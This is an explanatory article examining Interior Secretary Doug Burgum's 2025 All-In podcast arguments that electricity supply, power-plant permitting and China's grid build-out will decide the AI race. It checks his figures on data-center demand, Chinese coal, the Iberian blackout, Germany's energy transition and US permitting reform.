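# Doug Burgum on All-In: electricity, permitting and the AI race with China

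## The two conversations and the demand for power behind them

Doug Burgum is the United States Secretary of the Interior and manages most federal land and the minerals under it. He also chairs the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that tries to speed up energy projects. In 2025 he explained twice on the All-In podcast why he thinks electricity will decide whether the United States or China leads in artificial intelligence. AI runs in data centers, large buildings full of computers that draw power day and night. Burgum thinks America is failing to build the power plants to supply them, mostly because of its own rules.

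Burgum grew up in a North Dakota town of 300 people, built up Great Plains Software, took it public and sold it to Microsoft. He says he stayed at Microsoft for seven years, but the biography in *Powering U.S. Energy Dominance with Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, lists six years there, as a senior vice president. He then co-founded an investment firm, chaired software companies including Atlassian, and served as governor of North Dakota from December 2016 to December 2024. By the end of his term he was involved in 30 lawsuits against the Biden administration, many of them against the bureaus he now runs.

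Burgum also has a financial stake in the industry whose power supply he is trying to secure. *Burgum Wants Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), a news notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that he has invested tens of millions of dollars in AI while leading the effort to open public land to data centers. His investments don't affect whether his figures are right, but they are a reason to check them.

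### The podcast and the two appearances

All-In is a show about business, technology and venture capital, hosted by four tech investors or founders: Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Friedberg, who did most of the talking with Burgum, started the Climate Corporation and says he accepts much of climate science but expects innovation to solve many of the problems. Sacks held a fundraiser for Donald Trump in 2024 and was the president's AI and crypto "czar" in 2025. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reported that Sacks had since left the White House job but co-chaired the president's science council, on which Friedberg also sat.

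The first conversation took place at Cheniere's export terminal in Sabine Pass, Louisiana, where natural gas is chilled to a liquid (LNG) and loaded onto ships. The site began as an import terminal, when the country expected to run short of gas, and became an exporter after the shale boom. All-In released the conversation on May 6, 2025, and Friedberg asked all the questions. They first discussed Burgum's career and the terminal. The electricity argument then ran for about 23 minutes, from the eleventh minute to the thirty-fourth, according to the chapter times in All-In's *Doug Burgum, Secretary of the Interior* (2025). The conversation then turned to the value of federal land and, in a final chapter that starts after the 42-minute mark, the decline of American mining.

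The second conversation was shorter and more crowded. On July 23, 2025, All-In and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and tech investors, held a one-day event in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". The same day, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which recommended, among other things, increasing the energy supply for data centers. *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) described an audience of several hundred in the Andrew Mellon Auditorium, with Sacks, a serving official, on stage as a host.

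Burgum appeared there with Energy Secretary Chris Wright for about seventeen and a half minutes, between the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. Friedberg opened, Calacanis pressed them on solar power, and Palihapitiya asked about public opinion, nuclear construction and the shortage of gas turbines. Christian Garrett, a co-founder of Hill and Valley, asked the last question, about jobs. The machine-made transcript, Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 4*, numbers the speakers instead of naming them, but it is clear from the exchanges who is talking. Wright answered more of the questions than Burgum did, so some of the session's best-known lines are Wright's.

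This July event was separate from the annual All-In Summit, a conference for founders and investors where Wright was the energy speaker in September 2025.

### What the council does

Trump created the National Energy Dominance Council in February 2025, with Burgum as chair and Wright as vice chair. By Burgum's count, about half the Cabinet belongs to it, including the heads of Treasury, Commerce, Agriculture, Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency. The working staff is much smaller. In the May interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Burgum called it a "small tiger team" and compared it with a state governor's economic development office. He said it offers a "white glove, concierge service", looking for important projects that have run into obstacles and helping them get permits.

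By July, Burgum was also describing a role for the council in the supply chain. He told the audience that council staff were mapping equipment shortages and urging turbine makers to expand, because some of them did not believe the demand was real. He said the staff had also discussed the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial production, and that anyone planning a data center should talk to the council if they had not already. Burgum was still chair in February 2026, when he appeared under that title at the event on which FDD's *The State of American Energy Dominance* (2026) is based.

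### Capacity, energy and round-the-clock power

Much of what Burgum and the hosts argue about depends on the difference between capacity and energy. Capacity is the most power a plant or a grid can produce at one moment, in gigawatts (GW) or, for whole countries, terawatts (1 TW is 1,000 GW). Energy is what the plant produces over time, in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh). The capacity factor, which connects the two, is the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of what it would produce running at full capacity all year.

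When Friedberg told Burgum that the United States has about 1 TW and China 3 TW, he was comparing how much power the two grids could produce at one moment. The gap in electricity actually generated can be quite different, because some plants produce a larger share of their maximum output than others. For example, 1 GW of gas plants or solar panels would produce 8,760 GWh a year if it ran at full output for all 8,760 hours. Efficient American gas plants have a capacity factor of around 60 percent, which gives about 5,260 GWh. Large solar farms have a capacity factor of around 25 percent, which gives 2,190 GWh, so the gas plants produce 2.4 times as much energy from the same capacity.

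The two capacity factors also have different causes. Grid operators turn gas plants down when cheaper power is available and could run them more, but sunlight limits solar output. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW needs 8,760 GWh a year. Solar panels with 4 GW of capacity would produce that much, but nearly all of it in daylight. At night, the data center would need batteries, another plant or a connection to the grid.

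Engineers call solar and wind intermittent because their output depends on the weather and the time of day. Firm power is available whenever a grid operator needs it, whatever the weather. Baseload, strictly, is the minimum level of demand on the grid. A gas turbine that runs for 200 hours a year supplies firm power but does not serve baseload. Burgum uses "baseload" for plants that can run around the clock, such as coal, gas and nuclear. This usage is common and mostly harmless, but it can suggest that only such plants could serve a steady load.

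### The argument in four premises

Burgum never lays his case out in order. Put together from the two conversations, it has four premises:

1. AI needs far more electricity than America now produces.
2. China is adding electricity much faster, a good deal of it from coal.
3. Only plants that run around the clock will do. "You can't run an electrical grid with just intermittent power," he told Friedberg.
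4. Regulation is what stops America from building such plants, and the pipelines and transmission lines that go with them.

Burgum concludes that the United States should stop closing coal, gas and nuclear plants and permit new ones quickly, or it will lose what he calls the AI arms race and with it the ability to defend itself.

Not all of his recommendations depend on all four claims. Someone who accepts the first and fourth has a reason to want faster permits, for solar farms and transmission lines as much as for gas. The case for keeping old coal plants open also requires the third, or at least a weaker version in which nothing else can arrive in time. The second is why he considers the matter urgent. If the first is false, though, little of his case remains as an argument about AI.

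### How much power AI needs

In May Burgum drew on his own career to argue for the first premise. He said that in his thirty years in tech, "we never used more than 1% of the nation's electrical production". Computers, software and household appliances kept getting more efficient, so nobody in the industry had to think about power plants until AI arrived.

The 1 percent figure is too low for most of the past two decades. Researchers at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 61 TWh of electricity in 2006, roughly double what they used in 2000. That was 1.5 percent of national consumption, so the share passed 1 percent in the early 2000s, probably while Burgum was at Microsoft. The laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* gives the share as 1.9 percent in 2018 and 4.4 percent, or 176 TWh, in 2023.

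Burgum was talking about "the tech industry", but the laboratory's totals include the server rooms of banks and hospitals, and leave out tech companies' offices and the factories that make chips. If we count only the tech companies' own buildings, 1 percent may have been right for some years longer, but it seems very unlikely to have still been right in 2023.

His explanation of why nobody noticed is better than his number. The laboratory found that data-center consumption rose only about 4 percent between 2010 and 2014, even though computing grew enormously, because efficiency kept pace. Efficiency stopped keeping pace in the late 2010s. Servers with specialized AI chips consumed under 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Even then, AI hardware accounted for only about a quarter of data-center electricity, and ordinary computing and cooling made up most of the rest.

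Burgum's second piece of evidence was the tech companies' capital spending. He said the five largest American tech companies "showed up" at CERAWeek, the energy industry's big annual conference in Houston, with $300 billion of it, about $75 billion each for the biggest. He told the energy executives there that the companies had not come to sell them software. "They're your biggest customers," he said. When he was a corporate officer at Microsoft, he never attended a meeting about capital spending, because the company hired people and rented offices.

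The sum is about right. Early in 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned to spend a little over $300 billion combined, and they raised their plans during the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the same figure on stage in July and said it was roughly 1 percent of GDP.

The sum is hard to convert into electricity demand because it covers spending worldwide, and Amazon's share includes warehouses. Palihapitiya gave the July audience a figure that allows a rough estimate: he expected his own one-gigawatt data center in Arizona to need $25 billion of capital. At that price, $300 billion would buy 12 GW if it all went to such sites in the United States. The true figure is lower because some of the money goes elsewhere. Even so, several gigawatts of new demand a year from a handful of companies is a lot for utilities that had planned around flat demand for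 almost two decades.

The third piece is vocabulary. In July Burgum asked everyone to stop saying "data centers" and to say "AI factories", a phrase he credited to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. He said an ordinary data center processes a purchase or a health insurance claim, which helps two or three parties, while an AI factory makes intelligence, which is useful for everything. He is partly right, since a company running AI models does turn electricity into a product it can sell. But the phrase doesn't indicate how much electricity that takes, and Huang sells the machines that go inside. It is mostly useful for persuasion, because people who would object to another warehouse of servers may feel differently about a factory.

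The premise depends on forecasts, which agree much more on the direction of electricity demand than on the size of the change. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projects that data centers will use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of the national total. The range is wide because nobody knows how many AI chips companies will install or how hard they will run them. In January 2026, the US Energy Information Administration forecast that national electricity use would grow by 1 percent that year and 3 percent in 2027, with data centers as a main cause. That is a real change after years of hardly any growth, but it is far smaller than the tidal wave Friedberg describes.

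Wright's figure in July was higher, at more than 100 GW of new supply in the next five to seven years. His department had published a grid reliability study that month that projected about 100 GW of growth in peak demand by 2030, with only around half coming from data centers and the rest from other customers.

Burgum thinks the forecasts are, if anything, too low. He may be right, partly because estimates built around data centers hardly count robots, as Friedberg pointed out. Friedberg expects 100 million of them in the United States. If each drew 200 watts on average, which is a guess, they would need 20 GW, about as much as all American data centers used in 2023. But the forecasts could also be too high, because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same data center and build only one, so the requests add up to more than anyone will use. Wright complained in July of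 a similar problem on the supply side, where projects that will never be built clog the queue to connect to the grid.

The first premise doesn't depend on the high numbers, however. Burgum often uses Denver's demand, which he puts at one gigawatt, as a unit. By that measure, the low end of Berkeley Lab's range adds 17 Denvers of continuous demand between 2023 and 2028, and the high end adds 46.

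## China's power build-out and the case for round-the-clock plants

Burgum's favorite evidence that China is adding electricity faster than America is a figure about coal, which he gave Friedberg in May and repeated in July. He said China had brought on 94.5 GW of coal power in 2024, or "94 Denvers", more than California and New York have combined.

The number is real, but Burgum misread it. It comes from a twice-yearly review of Chinese coal projects by two research groups, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) and Global Energy Monitor. CREA's *When coal won’t step aside* reports that construction started on 94.5 GW of coal capacity in 2024, the most since 2015. Plants totaling 30.5 GW began operating that year, so he overstated the total by a factor of three. A Denver is also a unit of demand, and Chinese coal plants produce only about half of what they could, so even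 94.5 GW of them would supply fewer than 50 Denvers.

His claim was more premature than wrong, because plants usually open two or three years after breaking ground. China commissioned 78 GW of coal plants in 2025, the most in a decade, according to CREA's *Built to peak*. China commissioned another 30 GW in the first half of 2026.

The bigger problem is that Burgum left out the 356 GW of wind and solar that China added in 2024. In July he himself complained that a Wall Street Journal article praising Chinese solar power and electric cars never mentioned coal. Even if the new wind and solar plants produced only 15 percent of their maximum over a year, which is pessimistic, and the new coal plants produced 50 percent, wind and solar would supply about 53 GW on average and coal about 15 GW.

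Burgum also said that coal supplies 60 percent of China's power, and in July he raised that to two thirds. *China sees surge in coal power*, an August 2025 AFP report in The Daily Star, put the share at around half, down from three-quarters in 2016. His first figure was only slightly out of date, but the second was out of date by several years.

Chinese coal plants generated less power in 2025 than in 2024, even though China added 78 GW of coal capacity, because clean energy covered all the growth in demand. CREA attributes the building boom to a burst of permits after power shortages in 2021 and to coal-mining companies that want customers for their coal. Those companies backed more than three-quarters of the coal capacity that China approved in 2024.

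Coal generation then rose 3.4 percent in the first half of 2026. CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* estimates that China wasted 360 TWh of wind and solar power in those six months, about twice what all American data centers used in 2023. CREA blames long-term contracts that guarantee coal generators much of their sales, and it wants China to stop approving coal plants. Still, China has built more wind and solar than any other country and keeps building plants that run in any weather. This partly supports Burgum, though it supports using coal as a backup more than as the main supply.

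### One America every three years

Friedberg told Burgum that US capacity would grow from 1 TW to 2 TW by 2040 while China's grew from 3 TW to 8 TW. Burgum accepted the forecast and said this was the issue that kept him awake at night. For China, 5 TW in 15 years is 333 GW a year, or the equivalent of current US capacity every three years. In July Friedberg repeated the forecast but said China was adding the equivalent of US capacity every eighteen months, a rate that would add 10 TW by 2040.

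A terawatt in eighteen months doesn't follow from his forecast, but it is fairly close to China's pace at the time. China added 543 GW in 2025, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*, and at that rate a terawatt takes 22 months. Growth has since slowed. Installed capacity was 3.75 TW at the end of October 2025, according to China Daily's *China's installed power capacity up 17.3% by October end* (2025), and 4.16 TW a year later, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). At that pace, a terawatt takes about two and a half years.

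China now needs to add about 270 GW a year to reach 8 TW by the end of 2040, well below what it has been adding, so that forecast looks plausible and may be low. The forecast that the US will double its capacity from 1 TW in 15 years is less certain. That would take 67 GW a year after closures, and American developers added a little over 50 GW in 2025 before closures.

Solar and wind account for most of China's capacity growth. They made up 430 of the 543 GW added in 2025, about four-fifths, and about three-quarters of the growth in the year to October 2026. By the end of July 2026, China had slightly more solar capacity than coal capacity (1.286 TW against 1.285 TW), and solar was 31.5 percent of the national total, according to People's Daily Online's *Solar overtakes coal as China's top power source by installed capacity* (2026). But solar supplied only 13 percent of the electricity China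 used, Global Times reported in *China’s installed solar power generating capacity surpasses coal power* (2026).

Wind and solar together make up about half of China's capacity, but they supplied just under a quarter of its electricity in the first ten months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *中 재생에너지 설비용량 25억㎾ 돌파...60% 이상 비중* (2026). Comparing capacity therefore overstates China's lead in electricity, and will overstate it more as the solar share rises. China has about three times America's capacity but uses about two and a half times as much electricity, a little over 10,000 TWh in 2025 against a little over 4,000.

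The United States still compares poorly with China. Chinese electricity use was growing by nearly 5 percent a year in mid-2026, or around 500 TWh annually, which is almost three times what all American data centers used in 2023. Burgum is right on any measure about the speed of China's build-out, but his claim that coal explains it is much weaker.

### Why Burgum wants plants that run around the clock

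One of Burgum's two objections to relying on wind and solar is that they are intermittent. That is true, but the main dispute is over how much it costs a grid to cover the gaps in their output, and he gave Friedberg no figures for this.

His other objection is electrical. Coal, he said, has the characteristics "to maintain amperage and voltage". A coal, gas, nuclear or hydroelectric plant has a heavy generator that spins in step with the grid, and its momentum resists sudden changes. Operators can also raise or lower the local voltage by adjusting the generator's magnetic field so that it supplies or absorbs reactive power. This power flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work, but it affects the voltage.

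Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through power electronics called inverters. They can also control voltage quickly, but only if their owners set them up to do so and the grid's rules require it.

### The blackout in Spain

Burgum's main example was the blackout that hit all of mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, a few days before he spoke. He said Spain had celebrated closing its last coal plant on April 12 and its first day on fully renewable power a week later, and that the next week people were stuck in subways because running a grid that way "just defies physics". Coal had supplied only about 1 percent of Spain's electricity the year before, so closing one more coal plant can't explain much of the blackout, but his charge against renewables deserves more attention.

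ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, which finished its work in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind and attributes it to many interacting factors. Burgum called it a rolling blackout, which grid operators impose on purpose when power runs short. Spain had enough power, but the voltage on its grid rose too high.

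The sequence took less than half a minute, according to the slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Starting at 12:32:57, about 2 GW of wind and solar generation disconnected in three steps over 20 seconds. Generators disconnect automatically at high voltage to protect themselves. The ones that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21 the Spanish grid had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, and its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the rest, but that method is designed for a shortage of power and could not stop a voltage surge.

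Wind and solar plants did contribute, because they ran at a fixed power factor. The reactive power they absorbed therefore varied with their output and did not respond to the rising voltage. In a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), industry associations replied that Spanish rules at the time did not allow renewable plants to help control voltage.

Conventional plants were supposed to control the voltage, but the panel found their support ineffective. Some fell short of the requirements, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Grid operators also switched their shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand, and had only about 58 percent of that capacity connected at 12:32. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and the higher limit left little room before generators began to disconnect. The Spanish government's inquiry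 in June 2025 also faulted the grid operator for scheduling too few conventional plants to hold the voltage that day.

Burgum was right that coal plants help control voltage, and a few more conventional plants doing their job properly might well have prevented the blackout. But he was wrong to conclude that such a grid defies physics. Spain had a large solar fleet but rules from an earlier grid, and that mismatch contributed to the blackout. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reported that the panel recommended having solar plants help control voltage in future, and that it considers the technology for its recommendations ready to use.

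### Germany's spending, output and prices

Burgum also used Germany as a warning, telling Friedberg that it spent $500 billion on moving to wind and solar and now produces 20 percent less electricity at three times the cost. Each figure has some basis, but they don't belong to one comparison.

The spending figure is close to a 2016 estimate by economists in Düsseldorf that the transition would cost about €520 billion by 2025. German power plants produced about 630 TWh in 2010 and about 500 TWh in 2024, so a 20 percent fall is right if we start in 2010. Over the same period, household prices rose by two-thirds, from about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 40. Prices tripled only if we start in 2000, when they were about 14 cents, and ignore inflation, but output has fallen by less than 15 percent since then.

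Lower output also doesn't show that Germany couldn't produce more. Germans use less electricity than they did in 2010, partly through efficiency and partly because high prices have hurt heavy industry, and they import power when it is cheaper abroad. Some of the price rise came from the loss of Russian gas in 2022. Burgum mentioned Russian gas only as something Russia wanted Germany to depend on. He suspects Russian influence campaigns encouraged Germany to close its other plants, but he offered Friedberg no evidence. He also said Germany had shut down all its coal production, but coal still supplied about a fifth of its electricity in 2024.

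Burgum's argument is stronger on nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis, and gave up steady power that emitted almost no carbon. That is a good reason to keep working plants open, but it has much less bearing on whether to build wind farms.

### Old plants first, then gas, then nuclear

Burgum would start by keeping existing plants open. "Don't shut down any more base load, preserve what we have," he told Friedberg, referring to both coal and nuclear plants. In July Wright said that owners planned to close 100 GW of power plants by 2030, just as the country needed to add at least 100 GW, and that the administration was stopping nearly all of the closures. If both figures are right and all the closures went ahead, America would have to build 200 GW to end up 100 GW ahead. But the closure figure is based on owners' plans, and owners often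 change closing dates when demand or prices rise.

The administration has used emergency orders to keep coal plants running. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before its owner was due to close it. These orders last up to 90 days, and the department has renewed this one repeatedly. In December 2025 it issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado.

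Together these plants total roughly 3.5 GW, a small part of Wright's 100 GW, although other owners have postponed closures on their own. Old plants are also expensive to keep open and not always available when needed. Campbell's owner reported a net cost of about $80 million for the first four months, and the Colorado unit had broken down shortly before the order to keep it available.

Burgum would build gas plants next. Between 2025 and 2030, he said, "a lot of it's going to come back to LNG", because they are the fastest to get running. He presumably meant natural gas in general, since companies liquefy gas to ship it, while American power plants mostly burn it straight from a pipeline. Wright agreed in July that gas would be by far the main source of new electricity. Neither said how soon a newly ordered plant could start running, and buyers already faced a long wait for turbines.

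Nuclear power comes last in the order, though Burgum thinks it is probably the long-term solution. He expects small modular reactors in the 2030s. A factory could produce them to one approved design, and he likes that a customer could link several on site without new transmission lines. In July he said nuclear has a future but is not what the country needs in the next 24 months. Wright thought the industry would need government help for about ten years.

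This order makes sense if speed is the aim and the choice is among coal, gas and nuclear. It's harder to defend once solar farms and batteries are included, because they are also quick to build.

### Losing the AI race as a greater threat than climate change

Burgum accepts the extra emissions because he thinks losing the AI race would be worse. At his Senate hearing in January 2025, he said that without baseload "we're going to lose the AI arms race to China" (Brown, McDermott and Dura, 2025, *Trump's interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*). In May he told Friedberg that this was the real threat, not "one degree of climate change in the year 2100". He went further at a gas conference in Italy that September, saying, "What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race" (Schonhardt and Hiar, 2025, *Burgum: Losing AI race is more dangerous than climate change*).

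Burgum argues that innovation will solve climate change and that innovation needs electricity, so a country that limits its electricity to protect the climate defeats its own purpose. He also argues that AI now decides who wins wars. Without AI, he told Friedberg, the United States could not stop hypersonic missiles and might lose its fleet in the first hour of a conflict.

The military argument is stronger, but it shows only that falling behind would be dangerous, not that it would be worse than climate change. "One degree" also makes climate change look minor. Schonhardt and Hiar note that the world has already warmed by at least 1.2 degrees Celsius, so Burgum must mean a further degree or be using an old number. Innovation might make clean energy cheap without undoing the damage from emissions in the meantime. At the hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono objected that military leaders themselves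 describe warming as a cause of instability and war. When Schonhardt and Hiar asked the Interior Department how the AI race threatens people's existence, its spokeswoman did not explain.

Most of the power executives and former officials who responded to Burgum did not dispute his ranking. They argued that a country short of electricity should also build renewables, whatever it thinks about the climate. In April 2025 Burgum had said that the government's new fast-track permits would not apply to intermittent sources. In *The US can't win the AI race without renewables* (McDonnell, 2025), Andrés Gluski, the head of AES, a large supplier of power to data centers, said he used to argue for including some gas in the mix to make it cheaper and would now argue for renewables for the same reason. Bob Frenzel of the utility Xcel Energy expected some coal plants to run a little longer but no major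 revival, because wind, solar and storage cost less.

These executives have wind and solar farms to sell or build, just as Burgum comes from an oil and gas state. But they also have to deliver the power, and recent construction supports their case. Schonhardt and Hiar cite the US Energy Information Administration's finding that wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 percent of new capacity in 2024. Their share of the energy produced would be smaller, for the same reason as in China, but the figure shows what American developers can build quickly.

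Burgum answered that batteries cannot yet store enough solar and wind power for other hours at a reasonable price. He said a state that blocks gas pipelines and relies on wind and solar will get no AI data centers. Few of his critics propose relying on wind and solar alone, though he may be right about a state that did. Neil Chatterjee, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, said the left has to accept that America can't win the race without fossil fuels, and the right has to accept that it can't win "with fossil fuels alone", according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*.

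Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, took Burgum's premises as given. He told Schonhardt and Hiar that if the competition is existential and needs an unprecedented amount of energy, the United States should want more oil and gas "but also more of everything else". China is doing roughly that. In 2025 it opened 78 GW of coal plants, 430 GW of wind and solar, and about 74 GW of storage. It will also require new data centers in its national computing hubs to get 80 percent of their electricity from clean sources.

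## Permitting and what Burgum wants government to do

Burgum blames regulation for how slowly America builds, and he thinks it does most of its harm by cutting off funding. In May, Friedberg told him that the United States had added only 0.6 TW of capacity in 35 years and asked whether regulation was the only cause, or whether capital and public opinion mattered too. Burgum treated them as one problem. He said the Biden administration's rules had made it impossible to get a permit for a fossil-fuel plant, and "if you can't get a permit, then you can't get access to capital" or to insurance, so nobody builds the plant.

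"Impossible" is an exaggeration, since new gas plants opened every year under Biden, but people who finance projects describe the same mechanism. In JPMorganChase's *Cutting through the queue*, Fuat Savas, who co-heads the bank's infrastructure finance business, says America has plenty of capital but no clear answer about who can approve a project. His bank earns money when projects go ahead, so he has an interest in faster approvals. In a survey of renewable developers described in PV Tech's *Federal permitting delays in the US could drive cost of renewable energy*, 72 percent wanted more predictable outcomes from federal approval, and only 12 percent asked for shorter timelines.

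The argument explains why a project without a permit fails. It doesn't explain the 35 years nearly as well, because electricity demand hardly grew for almost two decades, so utilities had little reason to build. Even a company with every permit still needs turbines and usually a grid connection, and both were hard to get in 2025.

### A pipeline, two sets of reviews and a copper mine

Burgum's example of overreach is a gas pipeline that New York blocked when Andrew Cuomo was governor. A pipeline that crosses streams needs the state's approval under the Clean Water Act. Burgum thinks officials should ask whether the crossing will muddy or warm the water and hurt the fish. If it will, the company can drill 50 feet below the riverbed. He said New York refused over concerns about climate change.

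Burgum didn't name the pipeline, and New York refused several. It rejected the Constitution pipeline in 2016, citing missing information and damage to streams and wetlands. In 2020 it rejected a pipeline under Lower New York Bay, citing both water pollution and the state's climate law. So Burgum is right that climate was a factor in at least one decision, but the state gave water-quality reasons in both. New York approved the bay pipeline in November 2025.

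He also objects to overlapping federal and state reviews. A company can spend two or three years getting a federal permit and then have a state refuse, or get a state permit in six months and wait a full presidential term for the federal one. Burgum would drop one of the reviews and seems to trust the states more. He said he never met a Washington bureaucrat who cared more about North Dakota's land and water than the people living there. By that reasoning, though, New Yorkers should decide about New York's rivers. The administration has instead moved to restrict states' authority. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had just released a rule sharply limiting states' oversight of pipelines and mines under the Clean Water Act.

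Burgum's example of delay is Resolution Copper, a proposed mine in Arizona. He said the process began more than 29 years ago and that the Trump administration had needed about three months to get to a permit. Geologists found the deposit in the mid-1990s, but the company submitted its mine plan only in 2013, so the formal review had lasted between eleven and twelve years. Much of the dispute over the mine was about Oak Flat, a site sacred to Apache people that the mine would eventually turn into a crater. The administration also built on an environmental review that the first Trump administration published in January 2021 and the Biden administration withdrew weeks later.

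That reversal supports Burgum's complaint about politics better than the 29 years do. Even eleven years is longer than the US average for mining, which McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting* puts at eight to nine years, counting expensive projects more heavily.

### The trillion dollars in the queue

In July Burgum said there could be "a trillion to a trillion and a half dollars" stuck in federal permitting. He gave no source, but the consulting firm McKinsey estimates almost the same amount, $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. It found that companies and public bodies submit $240 billion to $280 billion of projects for federal permitting each year and that the average dollar is under review for four to five years. Multiplying the two gives roughly the total under review at any moment.

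That total is the value of every project in the queue, including those moving at a normal pace. It covers eight sectors, including transport and manufacturing, so only part of the money would go toward producing electricity. If the government cut the average wait from four and a half years to two and a quarter, companies would start work sooner and the queue would shrink by about $585 billion. That would be a large but one-time gain. Afterwards, companies would start the same amount of work each year as before, unless faster permits persuaded them to propose more projects.

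Lawsuits cause some of the delay. Most of them involve the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. McKinsey reports that opponents sue over about 30 percent of the projects that need the longest kind of NEPA review. A district court case typically adds one to two years and an appeal takes more than four, yet agencies won 80 percent of appeals between 2013 and 2022. These figures give some support to Wright's complaint in July that NEPA had become "an avenue for lawfare."

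In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, Liscow (2025) also calls NEPA a significant cause of slow and expensive building. He would limit lawsuits at the end of the process in exchange for giving the public more say at the beginning. On All-In, Burgum called for faster permitting but did not propose more public input.

### Help for single projects and one approval for many reactors

The National Energy Dominance Council's "concierge service" for stuck projects is Burgum's most direct remedy. An older federal program, created by a 2015 law known as FAST-41, suggests that this sort of attention speeds up decisions. Large projects can opt in to a public timetable and a shorter deadline for lawsuits, and McKinsey says those that do get decisions nearly 18 months faster than other projects. Some of that difference may come from better-prepared companies choosing to join. Personal help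 is also hard to extend to everyone, because about 100,000 federal actions go through NEPA review each year and a small staff has to decide which few to work on.

Burgum wants to change nuclear regulation so that regulators approve a reactor design once and then check that a factory keeps producing the same thing. He described crews who work on a reactor on site for a week, then have to redo the work because an inspector finds something a millimeter out of place.

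Part of this system already exists. Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses commercial reactors, has been able to certify a standard design for use at many sites. It certified Westinghouse's AP1000, but the two that Georgia Power built at Plant Vogtle opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. It certified a small reactor from the company NuScale in 2023, and the first planned project was canceled that year because of rising costs. Burgum's plan therefore depends mostly on the factory, which could lower costs if it had enough orders. No American company was mass-producing power reactors when he spoke.

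### Building beside the gas

Burgum likes small reactors partly because they can work without new transmission lines, and he reasons the same way about gas. Pipelines and power lines run for hundreds of miles, and opponents can block one by stopping it at a single point. He told Friedberg that if one mile of an 1,100-mile pipeline is on federal land, the protest will happen there. He was probably thinking of the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which is about that long. When he became governor of North Dakota in December 2016, thousands of protesters were camped near its route.

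In July he advised anyone planning an AI data center to build a power plant where there is stranded gas, meaning gas with no pipeline to market, and to put the data center beside it. He suggested the Marcellus field in Appalachia, the Permian in Texas and New Mexico, and the Bakken in his home state. Stranded gas is cheap because the producer has nowhere else to sell it, and in oil fields producers often burn it off.

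The product then leaves by fiber-optic cable. "No one has figured out how to protest a fiber optic cable yet," Burgum told an oil conference in Bismarck in May 2026 (Orledge, 2026, *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war ‘gift to the world’*).

Co-location removes the need for the two permits that Burgum worries about most. The plant still needs an air permit and turbines, and a site with no grid connection also needs spare generators to cover breakdowns. People can also protest the data center itself. At the same conference, Todd Staples, president of the Texas Oil and Gas Association, said that concerns about water, power and who will pay were real and that the industry was "getting some real kickback". Burgum called water use a "red herring".

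### Who pays for the grid

By May 2026, Burgum's advice had become more like a requirement that data centers bring their own power or accept being cut off at peak hours. Being cut off is less disruptive than it sounds, because utilities build for the few hottest and coldest hours of the year and have spare capacity during most of the others. A data center that gave up grid power for 100 hours a year would still have it almost 99 percent of the time, and could use batteries or its own generators during those hours.

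This position is sensible, but it weakens his case for round-the-clock plants. If data centers can leave the grid when power is scarce, the country needs fewer new plants than it would to meet their total demand at all times.

Burgum also told the Bismarck audience that data centers will lower the cost of electricity for consumers. They can lower it because much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer who pays a full share leaves less for others to pay. But they can also raise bills if demand grows faster than supply or a utility spreads the cost of new lines over all its customers. In PJM, the grid that serves Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, the price that generators receive for being available rose about ninefold in a July 2024 auction. PJM's independent market monitor attributed most of the increase to data centers.

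Both parties in Congress now accept that this is a problem. *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* (Daly, 2026) quotes Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, as saying a new permitting bill would make data centers pay "their fair share of the grid upgrades they require". After Trump signed it, the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reported that one aim of the law was to keep new AI data centers from raising consumers' bills. It will be hard to tell whether the law achieves this, because fuel prices and storm repairs also affect bills.

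### New roadblocks for wind and solar

"Doug and I are not here to tell anyone what to build," Wright said at the July summit. He said they were there to remove roadblocks and let investors and consumers decide.

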